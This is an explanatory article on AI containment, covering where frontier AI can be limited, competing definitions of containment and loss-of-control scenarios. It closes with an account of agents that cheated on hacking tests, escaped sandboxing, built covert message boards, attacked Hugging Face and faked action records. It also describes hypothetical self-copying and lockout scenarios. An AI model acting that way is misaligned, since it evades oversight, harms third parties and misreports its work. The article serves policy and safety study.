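# AI containment: limiting advanced AI, and planning for the failure of limits

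## Background: how advanced AI is built and where it can be limited

AI containment is the policy idea of keeping AI systems within limits that society sets on how capable they become, how fast they advance, who may use them and what they can reach. The debate mostly concerns frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A few companies make them, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the lead. These models write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly operate computers without a person directing each step.

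Making such a model takes several stages, from buying chips to releasing a product. Each stage gives a regulator something different to count, inspect, license or forbid, but some stages are much easier to control than others. For example, a data centre is easier to monitor than a finished model because it is a large building that uses a lot of electricity, whereas the model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

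### Chips and data centres

Three technical ingredients go into a frontier model: data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the computing work needed to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations. Specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do this work, and companies connect thousands of them in data centres. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the first phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

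*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips appeal to regulators. Chips are physical objects, so a seller or a government can keep them from a buyer, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. Large clusters use so much power that they are hard to hide, and officials can measure how much computing they do. A few firms also dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication requires. The paper discusses measures such as an international chip registry, compulsory reports on the compute used in training, and hardware limits on how many chips can work together.

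Control over chips may weaken with time. Sastry and colleagues concede that better algorithms and hardware let developers reach a given capability with less compute, and that some narrow but dangerous models never needed much. Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", weakens this control further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who used it to produce highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot advance the frontier, but it can bring other developers close to it cheaply. Control over chips therefore probably does more to determine who reaches the frontier first than to stop others from following.

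### Training runs

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units in connected layers. The strengths of the connections are called the model's weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and an automatic signal rewards successful attempts, such as writing a program that passes its tests.

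An AI model develops its abilities during training, without anyone writing them by hand. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes AI as "grown more than designed" and says that the company's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise it. A regulator therefore cannot tell from the plans for a training run what the finished model will be able to do, in the way an engineer might check drawings for a bridge.

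The training run itself is still a useful place to apply limits, because it has a start, a budget and people in charge of it. A law could require evidence of safety before a run begins or continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, calls for a similar rule requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run proceeds.

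Checking compliance is harder. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that their inputs have many other uses. This seems compatible with the claim that large clusters are easy to detect, since inspectors may be able to find a building but not tell from outside what its chips are computing.

A limit on one run can also push the work elsewhere. In August 2026 OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure research environments because of evidence that the model had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the reinforcement learning work the company analysed, chip use for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. Use for other models rose enough to offset about 85% of that drop, so total use hardly changed.

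A rule that counts only the computation used in pre-training will miss a growing part of what makes a model capable. Developers once got most of their gains from bigger pre-training runs, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that more of the recent gains came from post-training and from "reasoning systems", which do extra computation at the time of use to work through a problem.

### Weights and testing

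When training ends, the developer holds the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Limits on a company's conduct do little if a thief or a foreign intelligence service can steal the weights, so limiting AI at this stage depends on security. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a law requiring developers of advanced models to protect their weights to a strong standard and regularly stage mock attacks on their own defences.

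Before putting a model to wider use, developers test whether it can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and whether it behaves as they intended. Today this testing is largely left to the developers themselves. Amodei proposes making tests by a qualified third party compulsory for any model above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers.

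The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict what a model does in the world. It also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to find loopholes in the tests. A regulator who relies on a passing result could miss a dangerous ability for either reason.

### Use inside the company

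A company can use a new model internally before releasing it, and may never release it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. The paper shows that internal deployment differs from public release in more than the number of users. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. The company may also let a model write to its experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

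Outsiders see almost nothing of how AI companies use their own models internally, because they depend on what the companies decide to disclose. They can learn about a released product from user complaints, press coverage and the work of independent researchers. Yet the models a company uses internally today help determine what it sells next.

Internal use is therefore an important handle and, so far, a loose one. As the rules stood in January 2026, Kwon and Casper found gaps in all four frameworks that they compared:

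- The European Union's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", with an exemption for those that serve only scientific research.
- California's law on frontier AI names internal use explicitly but leaves the trigger word "extensively" undefined. Developers send in summaries of their risks, and nobody independent verifies them.
- New York's law has the same two gaps. It does make developers register, which tells the state who they are, though not which internal systems they run.
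- A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would bring enforcement only once a system goes to outside users.

The contrast that they draw is with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

### Public release

Most leading companies release a model by keeping its weights on their own servers and letting customers send it requests over the internet. The company can filter requests, keep logs, ban a user or withdraw the model, so a government can restrict the model by giving orders to the company. Amodei would let the US government block or reverse a release if outside tests showed unacceptable risk. His proposal follows the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

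An open-weight model is different because its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. This helps researchers and people with little money, but nobody can recall the copies. Users can also remove safeguards more easily and run the model where no one monitors them. Once the weights are published, new limits on the model itself can't have much effect, so any later limits have to apply to the people who use it or to what they can do with it.

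### Agents and network access

Much of the recent concern is about agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions with little human oversight. An agent consists of a model and software, known as scaffolding, that gives the model tools such as a web browser, a memory and a command line. The user states a goal. The model plans a step, uses a tool to carry it out, reads the result and plans the next step, and it can continue this way for hours. A chatbot's bad answer does harm only if a person acts on it, but an agent can delete files, send money or break into a server directly.

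At this point, developers can limit an agent by restricting which websites, accounts and machines it can reach. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards into research, internal deployment and external deployment stages. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that OpenAI trains its models in environments with no internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It also reported that, for research workloads, the company can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

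Such barriers are software too, and a model that is good at finding flaws in software may find flaws in them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that during internal cybersecurity tests its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face.

### Why companies use AI to build AI

Building a model takes a lot of skilled labour. Engineers write code and keep training runs going, and researchers design experiments and interpret the results. Most progress comes from many small improvements, and AI now does much of the work behind them. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour in its research organisation.

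Competition is one motive for automating AI research. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards automation because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and adds that greatly accelerating the field is not necessarily the right collective choice. The companies also hope that an automated researcher can work on safety. Anthropic tested this on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best that the strong model could do. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

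This trend could turn into recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. In the full version, a system designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement. Anthropic says that this has not happened and is not inevitable. People still choose most of the problems and decide which results to trust. Speeding up one part of the work also tends to move the delay to another, and human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Even so, the partial version has effects that outsiders can estimate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's recent progress was about twice as fast as before.

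### How capable models are in late 2026

A model's capability is usually measured by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that it can complete about half the time. Anthropic reports that its best model could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours two years later, and that this length was doubling roughly every four months. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

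AI agents' performance remains uneven. According to OpenAI's November figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for the systems that serve models to users. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research have become harder to measure. This is a problem for any limit that depends on knowing how capable a model is.

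### Loss of control and the three camps

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that there would be no clear path to regaining control. It judged that current systems lacked the abilities for this, but its evidence dates from before December 2025 and doesn't cover Astra or the other models of 2026. Recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors, increases the concern. Anthropic describes how the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could compound through this process, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control.

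There are three broad views on what to do. The first is to halt frontier development. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) raises this option in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* because he expects rapid self-improvement to go badly and probably to kill everyone. The second is to slow development down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that companies continue training but take the time to make each model safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. The third is to carry on and build defences, because supporters of this view believe that only powerful AI can secure the world's software and infrastructure against other powerful AI.

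Some people and companies hold views from more than one camp. Pachocki calls the need for defences the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, but in the same essay he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. OpenAI supports pacing the frontier, but it also urges governments to equip cyber defenders during a "defender's window", its term for a brief period in which AI may favour defenders over attackers.

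## What containment means

In debates about AI, "containment" can mean a foreign policy towards a rival state, isolating a single AI system, society's control over a whole technology, or a limit on how far AI may advance. A proposal can be containment in one sense but not another. For example, OpenAI confines individual models in isolated test environments while it continues to build more capable ones.

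### Kennan's Cold War policy

The American diplomat George Kennan made the word "containment" famous. In a 1946 cable from Moscow to Washington, he argued that economic and diplomatic incentives would not improve Soviet behaviour, because forces inside the Soviet system drove that behaviour. A year later, in *Foreign Affairs*, he called for "patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies" (reprinted in part in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Primary Sources from the Cold War*).

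Containment in this sense means resisting a rival power's attempts to expand, without appeasing it or trying to push it back. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *George Kennan and the Long Telegram*, Kennan thought success would also depend on how well the United States handled its problems at home, and he believed the Truman administration had made the policy more militaristic than he intended.

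The analogy with AI is loose. Kennan believed that the Soviet Union was the weaker side, had no timetable and would retreat when it met superior force, so a patient opponent could outlast it. AI spreads because companies and customers want it, and its abilities are growing quickly, so waiting may not help those who want to contain it.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, has done the most to apply the word "containment" to AI. In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) calls for an effort as broad as the West's in the early Cold War, but says he does not mean containment in Kennan's geopolitical sense. He wants a balance of power between people and their tools.

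### Confinement of a single system

Confinement means running one AI system in an environment where it can sense and affect the outside world only through channels its operators control. A common example is a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet connection. Engineers often call this containment too.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls containment "boxing" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which concerns hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises his list of ways to control such a system. One group of methods limits what the AI can do. It includes boxing, "stunting" (giving the AI inferior hardware or data) and "tripwires" (which shut the AI down automatically if it becomes too dangerous). The other group tries to shape the AI's goals.

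Confinement trades usefulness for safety. If nothing can leave the box, the AI can't hurt anyone, but nobody can use its answers. Every channel that makes it useful also gives it a way to influence the people or machines at the other end. Bostrom argues that even minimal communication leaves some risk.

### Can a program check whether any other program is safe?

Alfonseca and colleagues go further and argue, in a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their argument starts from the halting problem, the task of working out whether a computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently that no procedure can solve this for every program and input.

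The paper treats a superintelligent machine as a program, R, that receives data about the state of the world, D, and acts on the world according to its output. The machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. A strategy like that needs a harm checker, which takes any program and input and always answers correctly, in a finite time, whether running them will harm people. The proof shows that no such checker can exist:

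1. Suppose that the harm checker does exist.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, called HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then performs an action that harms people.
3. Running T harms nobody, because T is cut off from the outside world. If T eventually stops, HaltHarm moves on to the harmful action. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never gets that far.
4. Ask the harm checker about HaltHarm. "Harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that it runs for ever.
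5. The checker has now solved the halting problem for T and I, which could be any program and any input. Turing and Church proved that this is impossible, so the harm checker cannot exist.

The authors then assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program, so predicting its behaviour is at least as hard as predicting the behaviour of any program. They also cite Rice's theorem, which extends the result from harm to any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. They infer that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

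The proof is valid, but it shows only that no single method can give the right answer for every program. People can still check particular programs. For example, anyone can confirm that a program that adds two numbers and stops is harmless. The paper itself mentions formal verification, which engineers use to prove that restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling systems, behave correctly.

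The paper illustrates this with the "busy beaver", the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When the paper was published, nobody knew for certain which program with five internal states was the busy beaver. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled that case with a computer-checked proof, but the general problem remains unsolvable.

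The paper's definition requires the control strategy to let every harmless program run. A cautious regulator does not need this and can allow only programs shown to be safe. This will block some harmless programs, but the theorem does not rule it out.

The proof also assumes that the program can take a harmful action. Confinement tries to make such actions impossible, and whether it can do so depends on engineering and human weakness, which computability theory does not address.

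Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate some of this, replying that verification works only for narrow programs with limited inputs, whereas an AI that helps with epidemics or poverty must take in the whole state of the world. This is a serious objection to relying on proofs, and it already applies to agents that do open-ended work on the internet. They also acknowledge that people run billions of unproven programs every day without catastrophe, but doubt that this record would carry over to superintelligence.

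The result is therefore a good reason to distrust a universal safety test, but it does not apply to many other limits. A cap on the chips used in training, for example, does not require anyone to predict what the trained model will do.

### Suleyman's control of a whole technology

*The Coming Wave* (Suleyman and Bhaskar, 2023) defines containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". An extract from the book (Suleyman, 2025, in *FROM THE PAGE*) adds that this ability should exist at any stage of development or deployment. Suleyman wants to contain AI as a whole, along with synthetic biology (the design of new organisms).

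Suleyman thinks containment is needed because of how technologies spread. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and around 1,000 50 years later. As a technology spreads, people adapt it in ways its inventors didn't intend or foresee, and the more powerful it is, the more harm this can do. However, he also thinks that going without new technology could end in catastrophe. He therefore aims for a "narrow path" between too much openness and too much closure.

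The book ends with ten steps. They appear here in summary, drawn from a review by Mitcham and Fuchs (2024), in *AI's Wave*, and from an interview by Heuer (2024), in *AI and society*:

1. Fund technical safety research on the scale of the Apollo space programme.
2. Audit AI systems to verify that their safety measures work.
3. Use chokepoints in the supply of hardware, including export controls, to slow development and buy time.
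4. Bring critics into the work of building AI.
5. Have companies pursue goals other than profit.
6. Have governments build technology themselves and set standards, so that they know enough to regulate it.
7. Agree treaties to stop the most dangerous capabilities from spreading.
8. Create a culture in which developers share what they learn from failures.
9. Build a public movement that demands checks on AI.
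10. Make the other steps reinforce one another, so that they lead to a fairly stable balance and don't merely cause delay.

Since joining Microsoft in March 2024, Suleyman has shifted his emphasis towards the design of AI systems. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he distinguishes containing a system (securing and controlling it) from aligning it (making it care enough about people not to harm them). He writes that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to keep any system that continually improves itself both contained and aligned for ever, and that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how this could be done.

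Suleyman's alternative for Microsoft is a set of systems built for particular fields, such as medicine, with real restrictions on their autonomy. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that the company will put human control ahead of maximum capability. This promise is narrower than the programme in Suleyman's book because it covers only Microsoft's own products and does little to limit what competitors build. Suleyman concedes that less safe systems may develop faster.

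In 2026, Suleyman continued to call for wider limits on AI. In January, LatestLY reported his advice that the industry put safety and containment before full alignment. In September, he told the BBC that AI needed tighter guardrails and that unmanaged systems could evolve into a "silicon species" that competes with humans, according to Hunt (2026) in *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI could become 1 silicon species*.

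### Criticism of Suleyman's programme

Reviewers have doubted that anyone could carry out the ten steps. Mitcham and Fuchs find many of them "deeply naive and unrealistic". They argue that the Apollo comparison fails because landing on the moon was a well-defined engineering problem. Making AI safe across the world, in their view, is closer to ending poverty, which has no agreed solution or clear end point. They also doubt that any nation or international body could detect dangerous AI projects everywhere and stop them. Brad Worley, reviewing the book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, calls most or all of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of their cost and bureaucracy.

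Worley also objects that the book undermines its own case. Its first chapter, "Containment Is Not Possible", describes past failures such as the Ottoman Empire's attempt to restrict printing, while a much later chapter is called "Containment Must Be Possible".

Suleyman accepts the tension. The book calls its contradictory attitude to technology the most honest assessment, and in Heuer's interview he says containment looks "almost impossible in many respects" but people must keep trying. In *Containment for AI* he describes containment as a first critical step, not a final answer. Worley himself notes that the book offers the steps as a starting point for discussion.

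This reply explains why Suleyman keeps trying, but a need for containment is not evidence that it can work. He gives a better answer in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), where he credits strict licensing for making aircraft so safe. Licensing made flying safer but did not stop aircraft from spreading around the world. The example therefore supports the claim that society can control how people use a technology more than the claim that it can control who has it.

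The charge of vagueness is fair for only some of the steps. It is hard to say when a public movement or a culture of openness would be strong enough to count as containment. Audits and hardware chokepoints are more concrete, because a government can name the companies and machines they cover.

### A ceiling on how far AI advances

A ceiling is a maximum on how capable AI may become, or on a measurable proxy for capability, such as training compute. It prevents anyone from creating a system that exceeds it, however well they promise to confine that system. Suleyman's version of containment does not require a ceiling, since it could allow AI to keep advancing as long as society could still control it and shut it down.

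OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, calls for adjustable limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

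In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A moving limit can still constrain a company if someone else decides when it moves and on what evidence. But Downes's objection is hard to answer for now because, as Constantin notes, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

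Most current proposals fit one of the four senses more closely than the others:

| Proposal | Closest sense of containment |
|---|---|
| Sandboxes and automatic network cut-offs | Confinement of one system |
| Compute caps, which set a legal maximum on the compute used to train a model | Ceiling |
| Treaties that forbid AI above a given level | Ceiling |
| OpenAI's moving limits | Ceiling, relative to people |
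| Waiting periods, a fixed time before a company may use a new model to improve later ones | Societal control of speed |
| Amodei's plan to pace the frontier | Societal control of speed |
| Compulsory outside tests, with a government power to block release | Societal control of access |
| Emergency stops, the deliberate shutdown of models, data centres or networks | Societal control, through the power to close AI down |
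| Chip export controls against one country | Kennan's policy |

In the broad definition, which is closest to Suleyman's, containment means the limits that society sets on AI. These include ceilings, and confinement when an outside authority requires it.

### How containment differs from related policies

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend. Containment limits what the system can do, whatever it pursues, so it still offers some protection if alignment fails. Containment may also matter if alignment succeeds. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports Altman and Brockman's argument that a perfectly aligned AI could still be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. People who are confident that a system is aligned have less reason to limit it tightly.

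Non-proliferation limits who has a dangerous technology, but not necessarily what they do with it. If two governments kept superintelligence to themselves and developed it without restriction, non-proliferation would have succeeded but containment would have failed. Non-proliferation can still be part of containment, as in Suleyman's seventh step. It is also part of a strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, their strategy combines non-proliferation with deterrence, under which states would threaten to sabotage any country that aggressively sought to dominate AI.

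A pause stops some or all AI development for a time. Containment can include a pause, but it can also let development continue within limits, and it requires a plan for what happens when a pause ends. A permanent halt would in effect limit AI to its current level. Suleyman writes that he aims to keep AI safe and controlled, not to stop it.

Ordinary product regulation usually takes effect when a product reaches the market. An AI model can be dangerous earlier, during training or while its developer uses it internally, so containment has to cover those stages too. Suleyman argues that containment requires regulation, but also better engineering, international cooperation and public pressure.

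Resilience means reducing the damage once something has gone wrong, for example by repairing software flaws quickly or helping workers who lose their jobs. Joshua Huminski, in the Diplomatic Courier (2023), argues that this may be all we can achieve, because domestic politics and competition between countries leave little chance of a global agreement on AI. If he is right, governments should put most of their effort into defences. But resilience works best against harms that society can survive and repair, and it would help much less if people permanently lost control of AI.

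### Hard cases

Under the broad definition, containment requires a limit on AI's capability, speed, release or reach, and society must set that limit. In practice, the second condition means that the developer cannot simply lift the limit. Some borderline cases meet only one of these conditions.

Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, it is mostly beyond containment because society can no longer shut it down. Suleyman was more optimistic in his Axios interview, saying that even an open-source model needs chips and cables and that the internet is fairly well policed. Authorities can act against a large public service that runs the model, but they would struggle to find a copy on a private computer. A rule that stops a developer from publishing dangerous weights is containment, because it applies while the model can still be controlled.

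A company that delays its own work limits the speed of progress but does not meet the second condition. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. The pause may have reduced the danger, but OpenAI chose it and could end it, and its competitors remained free to continue. OpenAI argues for shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind. The same delay would count as containment if a law or binding agreement required it.

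Governments can use export controls to slow another country's progress, but these controls don't limit the exporting country's own progress. On their own, they are closer to non-proliferation or to Kennan's policy towards a rival than to AI containment. Suleyman includes them because they give governments time, so their value for containment depends on whether governments use that time to set limits that also apply at home. He told Axios that the thinking behind export controls could be used domestically, to restrict who develops the most powerful AI.

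A powerful model that only its developer uses may still have access to the company's networks and be helping to build its successor. The agent that escaped in September was still in training. Keeping a powerful model private limits public access to it, but containing it would also require outside rules on what it may connect to and whether it may help train the next model.

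## The catastrophes containment is meant to prevent

Supporters of containment have several disasters in mind, and a limit that works against one may do nothing about another. An AI system might escape its operators' control. People might use AI for a cyberattack or a biological attack. AI research might speed up until nobody can supervise it, or a model on which many services depend might fail. Each disaster would result from a series of events, and a limit helps only if it interrupts that series.

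### Loss of control of an autonomous system

Most accounts of lost control begin with a misaligned AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the safety research organisation Apollo Research, collected scenarios of this kind from earlier work. One of them, by Shah and colleagues (2022), runs as follows:

1. An AI system that writes software finds an opportunity to act without its overseers noticing.
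2. It breaks into other computers and runs copies of itself there.
3. The copies hack into financial systems and steal billions of dollars.
4. The system bribes people to approve whatever code it submits.
5. Anyone who tries to stop it finds their bank account empty and faces harassment online.

The second step matters most, because operators can switch off a system on their own servers but not copies they can't find.

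Stix and colleagues argue that society enters a "state of vulnerability" once AI systems have enough capability, access and authority to cause a disaster like this. After that, either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could trigger one. They expect society to reach this state because companies and governments gain from giving AI more access. Their argument is a reason to limit what AI systems can access, even for people who doubt that AI will develop its own goals.

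### Misuse for a cyberattack or a biological attack

In cases of misuse, the AI does what its user wants. An attacker first needs a capable model, and could pay for access, steal the weights or download an open-weight model. The attacker then gets past any safeguards and has the model find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them.

A biological attack requires more steps outside the AI system. A model might supply expertise that a group lacks, but the group would still need to obtain materials, produce a pathogen and release it. The response could then be slow. In a scenario by Bengio and colleagues (2025), which Stix and colleagues include, friendly AI systems help develop a vaccine, but clinical trials and manufacturing still take months or years. The attacker in that scenario is an AI system, but the delay would be the same with human attackers.

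The two dangers can also combine. Barnett and Gillen (2024) describe an AI that escapes from its data centre, contacts terrorist groups and helps them make biological weapons.

### Runaway recursive self-improvement

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. He warned that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

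As new generations of models arrive faster, safety testing may fall behind if it depends on human judgement. An AI company would then rely on models it has not properly examined to build and test their successors, and hidden flaws could compound from one generation to the next.

Faster research harms nobody directly. It makes the other disasters more likely because it leaves less time to notice a problem and correct it.

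### Failure of a model that many services share

Kalra and Boudreaux (2025) imagine an AI system for cybersecurity that works well and spreads across the economy by 2027. A year later, pursuing perfect security, it treats human delays as a risk and locks administrators out. Hospitals and ports slow drastically. People take the affected systems offline, but the AI persists in backups and in the software built into hardware, so recovery is slow.

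A simpler catastrophe could happen without the AI resisting at all. If many hospitals and banks use the same model, a faulty update could disrupt them all at once. Stix and colleagues think such malfunctions might still occur even if researchers solved alignment. An emergency stop could interrupt the same services, so authorities would need to plan for that too.

### Apollo's scale for loss of control

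People use "loss of control" for anything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to human extinction. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Their example is a coding agent that deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, but people can eventually do so.
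- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Degrees of catastrophe differ in severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI from doing more damage and halting any process it has already started.

The researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They used that cost to score both severity and persistence from 0 to 100, with this formula:

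score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Because the scale is logarithmic, each tenfold rise in cost adds about 7 points. Here are the 12 scenarios, with scores worked out from the formula:

| Outcome | Basis for the estimate | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | Average of total world wealth and an earlier estimate of the value of all lives | $543.5 trillion | 100 |
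| Pandemic that kills 25–35% of people | $50,000 for each death | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Decades of economic dislocation | Early years of the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| Terrorists release biological weapons with an AI's help | Cost of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| Security AI paralyses US infrastructure | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| Conflict between the US and China | Forecasts for a conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
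| Long blackouts in the US and EU | Value of the lost electricity | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| Email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | Extra medical costs in the US | $6.32 billion a year | 66 |
| AI copies itself and steals money | "Billions of dollars" in the original scenario | $3 billion | 64 |

Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion, or 62 points. A 2011 US government assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and they adjusted that figure for inflation. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which they place near the top of the scale for illustration. Eight of the scenarios count as bounded loss of control, and the four extinction scenarios count as strict loss of control.

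The three degrees are useful, but the scores are much weaker. Each scenario gets the same score for persistence as for severity, so the second scale adds no information. A brief disaster and a mild but permanent one could get identical scores. The estimates also put a very low value on human life, and "bounded" covers a pandemic that kills more than two billion people.

The study leaves out scenarios in which people survive but permanently lose power over their future, because these are too uncertain to cost. That is a large gap, since this is one of the outcomes that supporters of a ceiling most want to prevent. The study also doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is.

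### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gave each AI agent software with a known flaw. The agent had to exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the instructions ruled out any other method.

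Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents rarely gave up on these tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat instead.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. They got past both restrictions by exploiting flaws in an internal service for installing software, which they also turned into a message board. OpenAI gives this timeline:

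- 12 May: During a training run, an agent left the first message for other agents.
- Late May: An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access, but the people who later led the security response did not know how significant this was.
- 4–8 July: The agents' activity caused the service to fail. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed testing. The agents soon created a new board.
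- 10–13 July: Agents found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, had exposed online. They used these and previously unknown software flaws to break into the company's servers.
- 13–19 July: Agents broke further into OpenAI's own research systems and gained full control of one computing cluster.
- 19–21 July: A security alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face and made its involvement public.

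METR estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

The attack was an elaborate attempt to cheat. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected an automated scorer to check whether they had used the permitted method. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. According to both, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

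Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated for that reason, then continued when another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 7% of the transcripts METR studied contained faked records of the agents' actions, although all the fakes it found were small tests.

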